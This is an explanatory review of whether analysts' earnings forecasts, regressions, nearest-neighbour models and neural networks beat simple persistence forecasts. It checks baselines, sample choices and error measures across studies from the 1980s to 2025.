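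Suppose the invented retailer announces its fourth-quarter results on 10 March. Same-quarter persistence then gives a forecast of 0.44 for the next quarter. An analyst reads in the same announcement that the company has opened ten stores, and forecasts 0.47. By early May a competitor has reported strong sales, and the analyst raises the forecast to 0.48. The company then reports 0.49. Persistence missed by five cents and the analyst's final forecast missed by one, so the analyst was more accurate by four cents. Three of the four cents come from better use of information that was public on 10 March, and the other comes from updating the forecast after the competitor's report.

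The persistence forecast can't change until the company reports another quarter, so an analyst who publishes late in the quarter always has some timing advantage, even when the baseline uses the latest reported earnings. A researcher can separate this advantage from forecasting skill by scoring an earlier forecast from the same analyst as well, such as one from March alongside one from May.

Fried and Givoly (1982), in *Financial analysts' forecasts of earnings*, judged that the breadth of analysts' information mattered more than their use of news from after the end of the fiscal year. O'Brien (1988) argued that analysts start from something like a statistical forecast and add what they know about the industry, the economy and each other's forecasts. Kross, Ro and Schroeder (1990) found that analysts' advantage over the statistical forecast was larger for companies with more variable earnings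 and more Wall Street Journal coverage, and that it grew with the number of days between the statistical forecast and the analyst's.

### The early tests

Most of the early comparisons used data from the 1960s and 1970s. Bradshaw and colleagues collected the results, some of which are below, with errors given as percentages of actual EPS. Collins and Hopwood published their study in 1980, and Hopwood and McKeown published theirs in 1982.

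| Study | Sample | Forecast | Analysts | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Hopwood | 50 companies, 1951–1974 | Annual EPS, four quarters before year-end | 31.7% | 32.9% (best of four statistical models) |
| Fried and Givoly | 424 companies, 1969–1979 | Annual EPS, eight months before year-end | 16.4% | 20.3% (random walk) |
| Hopwood and McKeown | 258 companies, 1974–1978 | Annual EPS, four quarters ahead | 22.5% | 26.1% (random walk) |
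| Brown and colleagues | 233 companies, 1975–1980 | Quarterly EPS, three quarters ahead | 28.7% | 33% (statistical model) |

Analysts were more accurate in every test, but their errors were only 4% to 19% smaller than those of the forecasts they were compared with. Fried and Givoly used analysts' forecasts from about the time the last companies had published their annual results, so both sets of forecasts could draw on roughly the same company accounts. That makes their 19% one of the fairer figures.

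Analysts' advantage grew as the year went on. Collins and Hopwood found that with one quarter remaining, analysts had an error of 9.7% and the best statistical model had an error of 10.9%. The analysts' error was 11% smaller than the model's, compared with 4% smaller earlier in the year.

A 1987 study by Brown, Richardson and Schwager is more useful for quarterly earnings because it used same-quarter persistence as the benchmark. It covered 168 companies from 1977 to 1979 and reported the logarithm of the ratio of persistence's squared error to the analysts', which was 0.56 at a horizon of one month. If that is a natural logarithm, persistence's typical error was e^0.28, or 1.32, times the analysts', so the analysts' error was about 24% smaller. For annual persistence on the same companies, the figure was 1.08, which makes the analysts' error about 42% smaller. One month before the end of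 the year, annual persistence is a much more outdated baseline than same-quarter persistence, because analysts have already seen most of the target year's results.

By 1984 the question seemed settled. In *The Quality of Analysts' Forecasts of Earnings*, Givoly and Lakonishok (1984) wrote that recent research had found analysts significantly more accurate than naive models that extrapolate past earnings. Most researchers then stopped working on statistical forecasts of earnings, because analysts' forecasts were cheap and available electronically.

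The early samples, however, covered only 50 to a few hundred companies, nearly all of them large and well established because the statistical models needed long records. Few of the tests covered forecasts more than a year ahead. Researchers nevertheless later used analysts' forecasts for small companies and for horizons of up to five years.

### A test on 844,643 forecasts

Bradshaw and colleagues revisited the question in 2010 with far more data. Their draft covers annual EPS from 1983 to 2008 and includes 844,643 one-year-ahead consensus forecasts for 10,919 US companies, plus 715,730 forecasts for two years ahead and 545,354 for three. Few analysts publish a three-year forecast, so for most companies the researchers increased the two-year forecast by the analysts' long-term growth rate.

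For each company and month they calculated:

analysts' lead = (|persistence − actual| − |consensus − actual|) / share price

The table gives the average difference in accuracy between analysts and two persistence forecasts, in basis points of the share price. The first forecast is the last full-year EPS, and the second is the sum of EPS over the last four reported quarters. A positive number means the analysts were more accurate.

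| Months before the announcement | Lead over last full-year EPS | Lead over last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 62 |
| 4 | 201 | 73 |
| 8 | 95 | 59 |
| 11 | 35 | 46 |
| 12 | 134 | 60 |
| 18 | 38 | 9 |
| 23 | −14 | −3 |
| 24 | 66 | 12 |
| 30 | 0 | −22 |
| 35 | −41 | −26 |

For a $20 share, analysts' forecasts of full-year EPS were more accurate than the persistence forecast by 56 cents in the month of the earnings announcement and by seven cents eleven months before it. The persistence forecast was more accurate by about three cents at 23 months before the announcement and eight cents at 35 months.

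Eleven months ahead, before any results from the new year were available, the average error across the sample was about 3.8% of the share price for persistence and 3.5% for analysts, which gives the analysts a skill score of roughly 0.09. At 23 months the errors were about 4.6% and 4.8%, so the analysts' were 3% larger. The two-year result is better described as a tie than a win for persistence, because even a tiny gap is statistically significant with this many observations, and the draft calls the differences at 22 and 23 months economically trivial.

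### How an old baseline inflates the lead

Analysts' lead over the persistence forecast of full-year EPS jumps from 35 basis points at 11 months before the announcement to 134 at 12 months, because the persistence forecast relies on older data at 12 months. At 11 months, the company has just published the previous year's EPS, and persistence uses it. A month earlier, that figure is usually not yet out, so persistence uses EPS from the year before that, while analysts have already seen results for three quarters of the unreported year. The same jump appears between 23 and 24 months.

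Updating the baseline every quarter removes most of this effect. Suppose the retailer has reported the first three quarters of year two, and its full-year EPS will be 2.79. Carrying forward year one's 2.55 misses by 0.24. The last four reported quarters add up to 2.69, which misses by 0.10. An analyst who adds a fourth-quarter forecast of 1.26 to the three known quarters gets 2.75 and misses by 0.04. The same analyst forecast is therefore 20 cents closer than the old figure but only 6 cents closer than the updated one.

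Quarterly updating cuts analysts' lead in the announcement month by 78%, from 282 basis points to 62. Their largest lead is then 73 basis points, four months before the announcement. (The draft's text gives 62 as the maximum, but its table has higher figures.) Analysts no longer lead in any month beyond 24 months before the announcement.

The two columns use slightly different samples because the updated version requires quarterly data. At 11 months, both versions add up the same four quarters, so they should give the same lead, but the figures are 35 and 46 basis points. The change of sample seems to change the lead by about ten basis points, which is small compared with a fall of 220.

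The 62 basis points also measure the analysts' advantage over same-quarter persistence. By the announcement month, the first three quarters of the target year are public. The updated baseline adds last year's fourth quarter to those three, so its error equals that of same-quarter persistence for the fourth quarter. Analysts were closer by an average of 12 cents on a $20 share. This is one of the largest samples used to compare analysts with same-quarter persistence, but it covers only fourth quarters, and the analysts had up to three months of later news.

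### Optimism at long horizons

Analysts' forecasts for distant years tend to be too high. In the draft, the median consensus forecast was too high by 0.3% of the share price 11 months ahead, 1.0% at 23 months and 1.7% at 35 months. The median persistence forecast, which leaves out growth, was too low by 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.1% at the same horizons.

Optimism accounts for much of the analysts' error. At a horizon of 23 months, their forecasts missed in either direction by an average of about 4.8% of the share price, or 3.1% when overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Overestimates must therefore have contributed about 3.9 points, roughly four-fifths of the total error, and underestimates 0.8.

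This may explain why the analysts' lead came from so few forecasts. Eleven months ahead, 59,086 of the consensus forecasts predicted that EPS would rise, and their average lead over persistence was zero. The 11,789 that predicted a fall had an average lead of 209 basis points, so one-sixth of the forecasts produced the entire 35-basis-point average lead. An analyst who tends toward optimism probably needs strong evidence before forecasting a fall, and the persistence forecast does not use that evidence.

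However, the abstract of the article published by Bradshaw and colleagues in 2012 contradicts the draft on forecasts of falling earnings. It lists these among the cases in which the random walk was more accurate, whereas in the draft analysts were more accurate at all 36 horizons. The abstract does not explain the difference. Its other findings, on long horizons, small companies, young companies and large forecast changes, agree with the draft. Neither result for falling earnings is reliable until someone reconciles the two versions.

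Forecasts of large changes are a weak point in both versions. In the draft, analysts whose predicted changes were among the largest third beat persistence by 74 basis points at 11 months, but trailed it by 61 at 23 months and by 69 at 35. Those whose forecasts stayed close to the last reported figure kept a small lead throughout. A forecast of a large change two or three years ahead usually means fast growth, and Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok reported in 2003 that companies sustained above-median profit growth no more often than chance would predict. In their study, 12.2% did so for three years in a row and 2.6% for five, compared with 12.5% and 3.1% if each year were a coin toss.

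Lacina and colleagues extended the comparison to forecasts up to five years ahead. They took the June consensus for each year from 1988 to 2003 and followed the companies' earnings until 2007, which gave 27,081 company-years. Analysts were more accurate in the first two years. By the fourth and fifth, they were no more accurate than a plain random walk or one adjusted for economic growth, and in some tests the latter was more accurate. Compared with these naive forecasts, analysts did worst on companies with fast past growth and few analysts covering them.

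The sample included only companies that went on to report earnings for all five years, which probably helped the analysts. Companies that fail tend to earn much less than anyone expected, so the most optimistic forecasts of their earnings have the largest errors.

An older study conflicts with these results. Cragg and Malkiel examined forecasts that five brokerage firms made for 185 companies in 1962 and 1963. They found that analysts' five-year growth forecasts were better than assuming no growth, but no better than extending past growth. The sample is small and comes from only two years, so it does little to offset the later evidence.

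Analysts' growth rates seem to be less reliable than their forecasts for next year. Lacina and colleagues multiplied last year's EPS by the analysts' growth rate and got no improvement over the other forecasts. Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) instead used a naive rule to extrapolate analysts' one-year-ahead forecasts. This gave the most accurate forecasts of earnings two and three years ahead, better than both persistence and the analysts' own forecasts for those years. Analysts evidently know something about the coming year that the persistence forecast doesn't include, but lose the benefit by adding too much growth.

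Averaging the two forecasts can also help because they err in opposite directions. If persistence gives 2.00, analysts forecast 2.60 and the company earns 2.25, the errors are 0.25 and 0.35, but the average, 2.30, misses by only 0.05. In 1992 Lobo found that an equally weighted average of analysts' forecasts and a statistical model predicted annual earnings better than any single source. The persistence forecast can therefore be useful even when analysts are more accurate.

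### How often analysts win on quarterly earnings

Analysts should do best on quarterly earnings, where the horizon is short and recent news matters most. They usually beat the persistence forecast there, but by less, and less consistently, than their access to information would suggest.

Pagach and colleagues compared forecasts by the Value Line Investment Survey with those of the Brown-Rozeff model for 110 small US companies in 1988. They left out cases in which both forecasts missed by more than 100%, about a sixth of the total. The model was closer to actual earnings than Value Line in 128 of 366 cases (35%) for the next quarter, and in about 41% of cases for two and three quarters ahead.

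The median error for the next quarter was 16.7% for Value Line and 26.7% for the model, but either could be far better on a given forecast:

| | Value Line's median error | Model's median error |
|---|---|---|
| When Value Line was closer (238 cases) | 11.1% | 37.8% |
| When the model was closer (128 cases) | 32.4% | 12.5% |

Anyone who always picked the better forecast would have had a median error of 11.5%, but it is hard to know which one to pick. The model tended to be more accurate for smaller companies with fewer lines of business and more persistent earnings changes. When the researchers used such traits to choose between the forecasts for 1989, accuracy improved only slightly. A larger 1995 study of small companies by Branson, Lorek and Pagach also found analysts more accurate for the next quarter, with a median percentage error about seven points lower.

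Neither study compared analysts with the persistence forecast. Plain same-quarter persistence would probably have been more accurate than analysts somewhat less often than the Brown-Rozeff model was, since that model also uses more recent results.

Li, Yu and Liu (2022), in *A re-examination of analysts versus time-series extrapolation of quarterly earnings*, used a rule that is closer to persistence. With t as the quarter being forecast, their forecast for the next quarter is:

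F(t) = Q(t−4) + (Q(t−1) − Q(t−5))

This is the Watts-Griffin formula without its corrections for past surprises. For the retailer it gives 0.54, which misses by 0.05, as same-quarter persistence does.

The tie is roughly what we should expect. The rule's error is the difference between two neighboring year-on-year changes. If these changes have variance s² and correlation r, the rule's MSE is 2s²(1 − r), compared with s² for same-quarter persistence with drift, so the rule is better only if r is above 0.5. The coefficients that Ball and Bartov estimated for US companies imply an r of about 0.49. How analysts do against this rule is therefore a reasonable guide to how they would do against same-quarter persistence with drift.

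Li and colleagues found that analysts were closer more often than the persistence forecast was, but had a larger average error. For example, if analysts are a cent closer in nine quarters and 20 cents further away in the tenth, they are closer 90% of the time, but their average error is 1.1 cents higher. Analysts' record improved steadily between one announcement and the next, as we would expect if they had a timing advantage. Their forecasts for the next quarter were too low on average, while the persistence forecast had no consistent bias.

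The higher average error is hard to reconcile with analysts' 62-basis-point advantage in fourth quarters in the Bradshaw data. The two studies cover different quarters and use different rules, and a few extreme errors can determine the average in either. The finding that analysts beat the persistence forecast more often than they lose to it is more reliable, because extreme errors can't affect it. Pagach and Warr (2020), in *Analysts versus time-series forecasts of quarterly earnings*, tested the same assumption with ARIMA models, and Li and colleagues list that paper among recent work that casts doubt on analysts' superiority.

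### Guidance and forecasts that companies can beat

Many companies publish guidance, their own forecast of coming earnings, which analysts can use but a rule based only on past earnings cannot. Suppose analysts expect the retailer to earn 0.55 in the first quarter of year three. In April the company says it expects 0.46 to 0.48, and the analysts cut their forecasts to 0.47. The company then reports 0.49. The guidance has reduced the analysts' error from 0.06, which is larger than the error of same-quarter persistence, to 0.02, which is smaller.

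Analysts could probably beat the persistence forecast just by copying the company's own guidance, so beating it is not enough to show skill. The source of an accurate forecast makes no difference to an investor, but it matters when judging analysts' skill. Jennings (1985), in *Reaction of Financial Analysts to Management Earnings Forecasts*, set a stricter test. Managers probably know more about their own company, and analysts may know more about the industry and the economy, so analysts add something only if they combine the two and end up more accurate than the managers. If analysts merely copied the company's figure, he argued, regulators could require companies to publish forecasts and save much of the cost of producing analysts' forecasts.

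Managers also influence reported earnings. If the retailer is heading for 0.46 and analysts expect 0.48, it might postpone some advertising and report 0.48. The analysts' error then falls from 0.02 to zero and the error of same-quarter persistence rises from 0.02 to 0.04, though neither forecast has changed. Ciccone (2005), in *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties*, notes that many researchers attribute changes in the analysts' record to guidance, earnings management and smoothing rather than to better forecasting. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that managers' influence sets earnings apart from interest rates and economic growth, for which statistical forecasts have often beaten the experts.

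Companies like to beat analysts' forecasts, and analysts have a reason to let them. CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* describes experiments with 47 analysts at one brokerage firm and 34 at another, in which forecasts moved from optimistic to pessimistic as the results approached. The analysts thought this pattern helped their relations with managers and clients. It fits the two biases described above, with forecasts too high years ahead and too low in the last quarter.

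Analysts' late pessimism makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate, but normally still more accurate than persistence. In the guidance example, the analysts might privately expect 0.49 and publish 0.47 so that the company can beat it. This adds two cents to their error, but their forecast is still three cents closer to actual earnings than the persistence forecast. Their early optimism reduces accuracy more because it is larger and because analysts have little news about distant years to offset it.

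In October 2000 a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving important information to favored analysts before the public. In the draft by Bradshaw and colleagues, analysts' lead over persistence was nevertheless larger after the rule at 32 of the 36 horizons, once the researchers controlled for company size, the number of analysts and other factors. They cite evidence that analysts did more of their own research after the rule and became less biased. Companies may also have put into public guidance what they used to say in private.

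### Small companies and companies without analysts

Analysts' accuracy advantage over the persistence forecast is smallest for the companies they follow least. The table shows this advantage for several groups in the same draft, in basis points of the share price, using the last full-year EPS as the persistence forecast. Small companies are those with sales below the median for all US companies in Compustat.

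| Companies | 11 months | 23 months | 35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | −14 | −41 |
| In I/B/E/S for five years or more | 41 | 3 | −12 |
| In their first year in I/B/E/S | 18 | −56 | −116 |
| Small | 22 | −47 | −105 |
| With one or two analysts | 12 | −42 | −82 |

For established companies, the persistence forecast and analysts were about equally accurate at a 23-month horizon. Most of the persistence forecast's advantage at long horizons therefore comes from young and small companies, which the early studies left out. Yet the persistence forecast was less accurate for new companies than for established ones. At 11 months, its average error was 4.3% of the share price for companies in their first year in I/B/E/S, compared with 3.5% for established companies. Analysts' errors were smaller, at 4.1% and 3.1%, but the gap between new and established companies was wider for analysts than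 for persistence.

The pattern reverses close to the announcement. In the final month, analysts were more accurate than the persistence forecast by 377 basis points for companies with one or two analysts, compared with 282 for the whole sample. Earnings at such companies change a lot in a year, so a year-old figure is a poor forecast, and even a single analyst who has read the last three quarterly reports can improve on it greatly.

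These tests can't include companies that no analyst covers. Until the early 1990s, about half of US public companies had no analyst forecast. In later years about a quarter still had none, and these were mostly tiny, with median total assets below $100 million. Analysts also choose which companies to follow, and they may avoid those whose prospects look poor or whose accounts reveal little. The tests therefore measure analysts' lead over the persistence forecast only among companies that analysts chose to cover.

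If the pattern in the table extends to companies with no analyst coverage, an analyst who began to cover one would improve little on a persistence forecast made just after the annual results, but would improve on it more as quarterly reports came in. A forecaster could get much of that later improvement without an analyst by using the sum of the latest four quarters' earnings as the forecast and updating it each time the company reports.

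## Have statistical and machine-learning models beaten it?

For a company that no analyst follows, the main alternative to persistence is a statistical model. Models fitted to one company's history rarely beat persistence on annual earnings, so researchers began fitting one model to thousands of companies at once. The best of these beat persistence on annual earnings, but by only about 3% to 7% in the fairest large test. For quarterly earnings, a neural network beat last-quarter persistence by 18%, though much of that lead probably comes from seasonality.

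### What pooling gains and loses

With ten years of one company's earnings, estimating two coefficients adds about 20% to the MSE, and this increase halves each time the number of observations doubles. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2021) fitted a seven-coefficient model to an average of 39,907 company-years at a time, which reduces the increase to about 0.02%. Companies go through the same recessions, so their results are not independent. But even if 40,000 company-years were equivalent to only 400 independent observations, the increase would be under 2%. A pooled model can also forecast for young companies, because it needs only a year or two of each company's own data.

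The assumption that companies behave alike has a cost of its own. Suppose that each company's earnings return to a normal level, and that 60% of any gap remains after a year (f = 0.6). The normal level differs between companies, and those differences have three times the variance V of one company's earnings around its own normal level. A regression of next year's earnings on this year's, across all companies, then has a slope of:

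(3V + 0.6V) / (3V + V) = 0.9

Most high earners in such a sample have a high normal level, which lasts, so the regression predicts only a small decline. Its MSE is 0.76V, compared with 0.80V for persistence and 0.64V for a forecaster who knew every company's normal level. Pooling has removed the estimation error, but the regression's MSE is only 5% below that of persistence, whereas knowing the normal levels would reduce it by 20%. To get closer to 20%, a model needs information about each company's normal level, such as its dividends or an extra year of earnings.

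### Regressions across companies

Fama and French predicted annual earnings in this way in 2000, using each company's latest earnings, market value and dividends. Hou, van Dijk and Zhang (2012) used earnings, total assets, dividends and accruals, which are the part of profit that does not match cash received or paid in the year. They also included whether each company paid dividends and whether it made a loss. One of Li and Mohanram's 2014 models uses only a company's latest earnings and whether it made a loss.

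Easton and colleagues estimated that last model on US data, after dividing all earnings by market value. In per-share terms, their average coefficients give:

after a profit: forecast = 0.02 × price + 0.50 × EPS

after a loss: forecast = −0.05 × price + 0.52 × EPS

For a $20 share, the model forecasts EPS of $1.40 after EPS of $2.00, $0.60 after $0.40, and a loss of about $4.10 after a loss of $6.00. It predicts no change when EPS is 4% of the price, a price-to-earnings ratio of 25. The model forecasts rising earnings for companies with higher ratios and falling earnings for those with lower ratios, so it draws on investors' expectations as well as on past earnings.

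Easton and colleagues compared these regressions with annual persistence on 62,710 company-years from 1998 to 2018. They left out financial and regulated companies. They also removed special items, such as restructuring charges, from all earnings figures, which helps persistence. The errors below are percentages of market value. The nearest-neighbor model in the last row is their own.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error | RMSE |
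|---|---|---|---|
| Annual persistence | 7.28 | 2.65 | 19.1 |
| Hou, van Dijk and Zhang | 7.14 | 3.07 | 18.6 |
| Li and Mohanram | 7.15 | 3.04 | 18.6 |
| Li and Mohanram, fitted by stage of company life | 7.00 | 2.95 | 18.6 |
| Nearest neighbors | 6.80 | 2.56 | 18.5 |

The Hou regression beat persistence by 2% on mean absolute error but lost to it by 16% on the median, so it was better at avoiding huge misses but worse for the typical company. This is probably because the formula above halves the effect of last year's earnings for every company, which helps after an extreme year but does harm when earnings are steady. For example, it forecasts a 30% drop in EPS for a stable business with EPS of $2.00 and a $20 share price.

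A researcher could therefore report either result, depending on the error measure and the sample. Gerakos and Gramacy (2013) tried a range of complex models, including decision trees, which sort companies into groups by yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which average many such trees. None beat the random walk. In a working paper, Jules van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that the commonly used linear regression models do not work on new data and are inferior to analysts.

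Hess and Lorsbach (2019) thought it was unfair to compare the regressions with analysts, because most of the regressions ignored quarterly results. They added earnings from the quarters already reported to a forecast for the rest of the year. Scherrmann and Elsas (2023) say in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* that this made the forecasts much more accurate, though still less accurate than analysts'.

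### Using daily market data

Analysts can also revise their forecasts on any day, while a model based only on company accounts cannot be updated until the next report. Ball and Ghysels (2018) addressed this with mixed-frequency regressions, which combine quarterly accounts with more frequent data such as share returns, volatility and oil prices.

An ordinary regression on a quarter's daily returns would need about 63 coefficients, one for each trading day. A mixed-frequency regression replaces them with a smooth curve of weights:

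F = a + b × (quarterly accounts) + c × Σ w(k) × (return k days ago)

One or two numbers set the shape of the whole curve w, so the forecaster has only a few coefficients to estimate. For example, if the weight falls by 5% with each day further back, the latest 20 days receive about two-thirds of the total weight. The forecaster can recalculate F every evening.

Scherrmann and Elsas report that these forecasts were more accurate than analysts' forecasts, and that combining the two was more accurate than using analysts' forecasts alone. Neither result compares the forecasts with persistence. They also point out that the method needs so many data series that the sample consists mostly of large, established companies. If a forecast of this kind did beat persistence, part of the improvement would come from a timing advantage.

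### Matching earnings histories

The nearest-neighbor model in the table above forecasts a company's earnings from similar past cases, without using coefficients. Easton and colleagues searched the previous ten years of data for the 90 cases, from any company, whose last two years of earnings looked most like those of the company being forecast. They then looked up what the company in each case earned the following year. The forecast is the median of those 90 figures, as a share of market value.

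They illustrate the method by forecasting Walmart's 2011 earnings, using five-year histories and only ten neighbors to keep the example small. The ten matches came from a broad range of industries, and one was Walmart itself a year earlier. In the year after the match, the ten companies' earnings ranged from 1.5% to 8.4% of market value, with a median of 7.6%. Multiplying that median by Walmart's market value of about $202 billion gave a forecast of about $15.4 billion.

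The second year of history helps distinguish companies that would get the same forecast from a one-year regression. A company that earned 10% of its market value in both years probably has a high normal level, while one that went from 4% to 10% may have had a windfall. The median also keeps a few extreme neighbors from distorting the forecast.

Easton and colleagues chose 90 neighbors and two years of history using data that ended in 1995, before their test period began. Longer histories made the forecasts worse, because each added year makes close matches harder to find. Matching on accruals and total assets as well as earnings made almost no difference, and adding dividends to those raised the mean absolute error by about 2%. Matching on profit margin and asset turnover (sales divided by total assets) instead of earnings raised it by 19%. Only 16% of the average company's neighbors came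 from its own industry.

The model's mean absolute error was 6.6% smaller than that of persistence, and its median error was 3.4% smaller. On a $20 share, that is a mean error of $1.36 instead of $1.46, and a median error of 51 cents instead of 53. For earnings two and three years ahead, the model's mean error was about 8% smaller. For companies without analyst coverage, its mean error was 5.6% smaller, but the difference in medians was not statistically significant.

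The model beat persistence by the most when it forecast a large change in earnings, whereas analysts did worst against persistence when they forecast large changes two or three years ahead. Even so, persistence was closer to actual earnings than the model was in more than a quarter of cases. These results are good evidence that a model using only past earnings and market values can beat annual persistence. They also suggest that the margin is small when both forecasts start from the latest annual figure and use the same definition of earnings.

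### A neural network for quarterly and annual earnings

A neural network is a model with many weights, which a computer adjusts to reduce the error on past data. In *Improving Factor-Based Quantitative Investing by Forecasting Company Fundamentals*, Alberg and Lipton (2017) trained networks on five years of company accounts at a time and reported a significantly lower mean squared error than that of a naive forecast. In 2020, Elend and colleagues applied networks to quarterly earnings.

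Scherrmann and Elsas built a recurrent network, which processes a company's last 20 quarters in order and updates a running summary after each one. The inputs for each quarter are earnings, dividends, accruals, total assets and the fraction of assets financed by shareholders. The network combines the summary with market data, including the company's share return and trading volume over the three months before the announcement, to forecast earnings for the quarter and for the year. Scherrmann and Elsas filled gaps in the records with zeros to include companies with only one earlier quarter of data.

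They trained the network on 293,605 earnings results from 1990 to 2010, used results from 2010 to 2014 to choose its settings, and tested it on results from 2014 to 2021. After they removed shares priced below $5, cases without an analyst forecast and extreme errors, about 50,000 forecasts of each kind remained. The table gives median absolute percentage errors.

| Forecast | Quarterly EPS | Annual EPS |
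|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 26.67% | 25.49% |
| Neural network | 30.74% | 19.39% |
| Hess and Lorsbach regression | 50.33% | 28.16% |
| Random walk | 37.55% | 34.43% |

The network's error was 18% smaller than the random walk's for quarterly EPS and 44% smaller for annual EPS. Analysts' errors were 29% and 26% smaller, respectively. The regression's quarterly result means little because Hess and Lorsbach did not design the model for single quarters. To get quarterly forecasts, Scherrmann and Elsas divided its forecast for the rest of the year equally among the remaining quarters, which ignores seasonality.

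#### Which quarter did the random walk carry forward?

Scherrmann and Elsas do not state the answer, but one of their other tests provides it. They took the random walk from Bradshaw and colleagues, who used it for annual earnings.

In that test, they sorted quarterly results into three classes: EPS had risen by more than 5% from the same quarter a year earlier, fallen by more than 5%, or changed by less. They scored each forecast by the share of each class it identified correctly, averaged across the three classes. Same-quarter persistence always predicts no change from a year earlier, so it would get all of the third class right and none of the other two, for a score of 33.33%. Annual persistence got that score in the annual version of the test. The quarterly random walk scored 53.84%, so it cannot be same-quarter persistence and is almost certainly last-quarter persistence.

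The quarterly errors by industry fit that conclusion:

| Industry | Random walk | Network | Network's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 69.19% | 70.72% | −2% |
| Healthcare | 24.99% | 25.26% | −1% |
| Technology | 36.21% | 32.74% | 10% |
| Industrials | 34.50% | 28.29% | 18% |
| Consumer cyclicals | 47.96% | 33.66% | 30% |
| Utilities | 53.81% | 23.33% | 57% |

Utilities have steady earnings from year to year, and annual persistence missed their EPS by only 15%. The error on their quarterly EPS was 54%, which makes sense if the forecast for spring repeats the winter figure. The network beat the random walk most clearly in utilities and consumer cyclicals, which include retailers, and did not beat it in healthcare or energy.

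Much of the network's 18% lead therefore probably comes from adjusting for seasonality, which same-quarter persistence does automatically. The lead was 10% in technology, where seasonality should matter less, so the network does seem to add something else. But the test does not show that the network would beat the better of the two persistence forecasts for each company.

The network also had no advantage in predicting whether quarterly EPS would rise, fall or stay about the same. The published accuracy scores imply that last-quarter persistence classified 65.5% of results correctly, compared with 65.1% for the network and 68.5% for analysts. The network's lead over persistence in percentage error shrank during the pandemic, from 23% before February 2020 to 5% afterwards. In 2021 their errors were nearly equal, at 33.3% for the network and 33.4% for persistence.

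#### Why the annual lead is so large

The annual comparison, like many tests of analysts, uses an outdated baseline. The random walk carries forward the last full-year EPS all year, while the network and the analysts can use each quarter's earnings as the company reports them.

| Quarters of the year already reported | Analysts | Network | Annual persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
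| One | 27.4% | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Two | 24.0% | 16.4% | 34.4% |
| Three | 20.5% | 11.5% | 35.0% |

The network's error was only 5% smaller than persistence's before the company had reported any of the year's quarters, a margin close to the nearest-neighbor model's. Once the company had reported three quarters, the network's error was 67% smaller than persistence's.

A rough calculation suggests that most of that 67% comes from the choice of baseline. With three quarters known, only the fourth can cause an error in the annual figure. The network's median error was 36.2% for fourth-quarter EPS and 11.5% for the year, a ratio of about 0.32. Last-quarter persistence had a fourth-quarter error of 41.8%. If the same ratio applies, adding its forecast to the three known quarters would have given an annual error of about 13%. The network's error would be about 14% lower than that.

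#### GAAP figures and deleted errors

Scherrmann and Elsas took actual earnings from Compustat, measured before extraordinary items but after most other one-off charges. This measure is close to GAAP earnings, while the analysts in I/B/E/S mostly forecast street earnings. The mismatch makes the analysts look less accurate than they were, and it casts doubt on the finding that the network beat them on annual EPS.

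The analysts' errors seem to come from a mismatch between the street earnings they forecast and the GAAP earnings used to score them. Street earnings are higher than GAAP earnings whenever a company leaves out a charge. Shortly before the annual results, with three quarters already public, the median analyst forecast was still 11% too high, although analysts' forecasts are usually slightly too low by then. The analysts' annual error was 7% for utilities and 50% for technology companies, many of which exclude the cost of paying staff in shares from their street earnings.

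The comparison between the network and persistence is safer, because both forecasts are based on the same kind of earnings they are tested against. However, GAAP earnings contain more one-off items than street earnings, and each one adds to the error of persistence twice, first when it occurs and again when it is carried into a later forecast. The network can give an unusual quarter less weight, so its lead would probably be smaller on street earnings.

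Scherrmann and Elsas removed the smallest 5% and largest 5% of percentage errors because such errors become enormous when EPS is near zero. If the errors were signed, this removed the worst misses in both directions. The median of the remaining absolute errors is then roughly the 45th percentile of the original ones, so the published errors are somewhat too low.

A median barely reacts to extreme values, so the deletion was hardly necessary, and it could favor one forecaster. Every forecast in the table covers the same number of cases, but Scherrmann and Elsas do not explain whose errors they used to choose which cases to drop. If they used the network's, they removed its worst errors but kept some of its rivals' worst errors.

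The GAAP mismatch does not arise for companies without analyst coverage. For these companies, the network missed quarterly EPS by 43.4% and last-quarter persistence missed it by 51.7%, so the network's error was 16% lower. This is one of the paper's more useful results, although the baseline is still only last-quarter persistence.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (Divo, Endress and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, tested 24 models on 2,527 companies from 2009 to 2023. One of them, "ARMean(1)", is persistence under another name, because it averages only the most recent value. The models forecast revenue, operating income, net income, operating cash flow and shareholders' equity up to four quarters ahead. Every figure except equity covered twelve months, so seasonality largely cancels out and the baseline resembles annual persistence updated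 every quarter.

Persistence had the lowest mean absolute error of all the models, at 0.166 in standardized units, against 0.175 for the best recurrent network. It also did better on a percentage error that divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the actual figure. But the network's mean squared error was 14% lower. As with the regressions above, the more complex model avoided some very large misses but had a higher mean absolute error.

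These averages cover all five quantities, including equity, which changes so slowly that persistence predicts it very well. They therefore do not show which model was best for net income alone. The sample also leaves out companies that failed, because it includes only those that stayed listed throughout and were worth at least €1 billion at some point.

Divo and colleagues conclude that simple baselines are hard to beat with single-number forecasts, but that neural networks are clearly better at forecasting a range of outcomes. The second conclusion is less secure when the baseline is persistence, because they scored persistence as a single number with no range. They could have built one from the size of each company's past earnings changes.

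Hess, Simon and Weibels (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts*, used every item in Compustat's financial statements to forecast annual EPS. Their combination of tree models and a neural network was about 11% more accurate than the best linear approach one year ahead, and about 6% more accurate five years ahead. The rival models they name are all linear regressions, not random walks.

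An 11% improvement on a regression may not be an improvement on persistence. If it applied equally to the mean and median errors of the Hou regression in the earlier table, the mean error would be 13% lower than that of persistence, but the median error would be 3% higher. Hess and colleagues also found that a linear formula could reproduce 90–94% of the variation in their one-year forecasts, so complex relationships between the variables added fairly little at that horizon.

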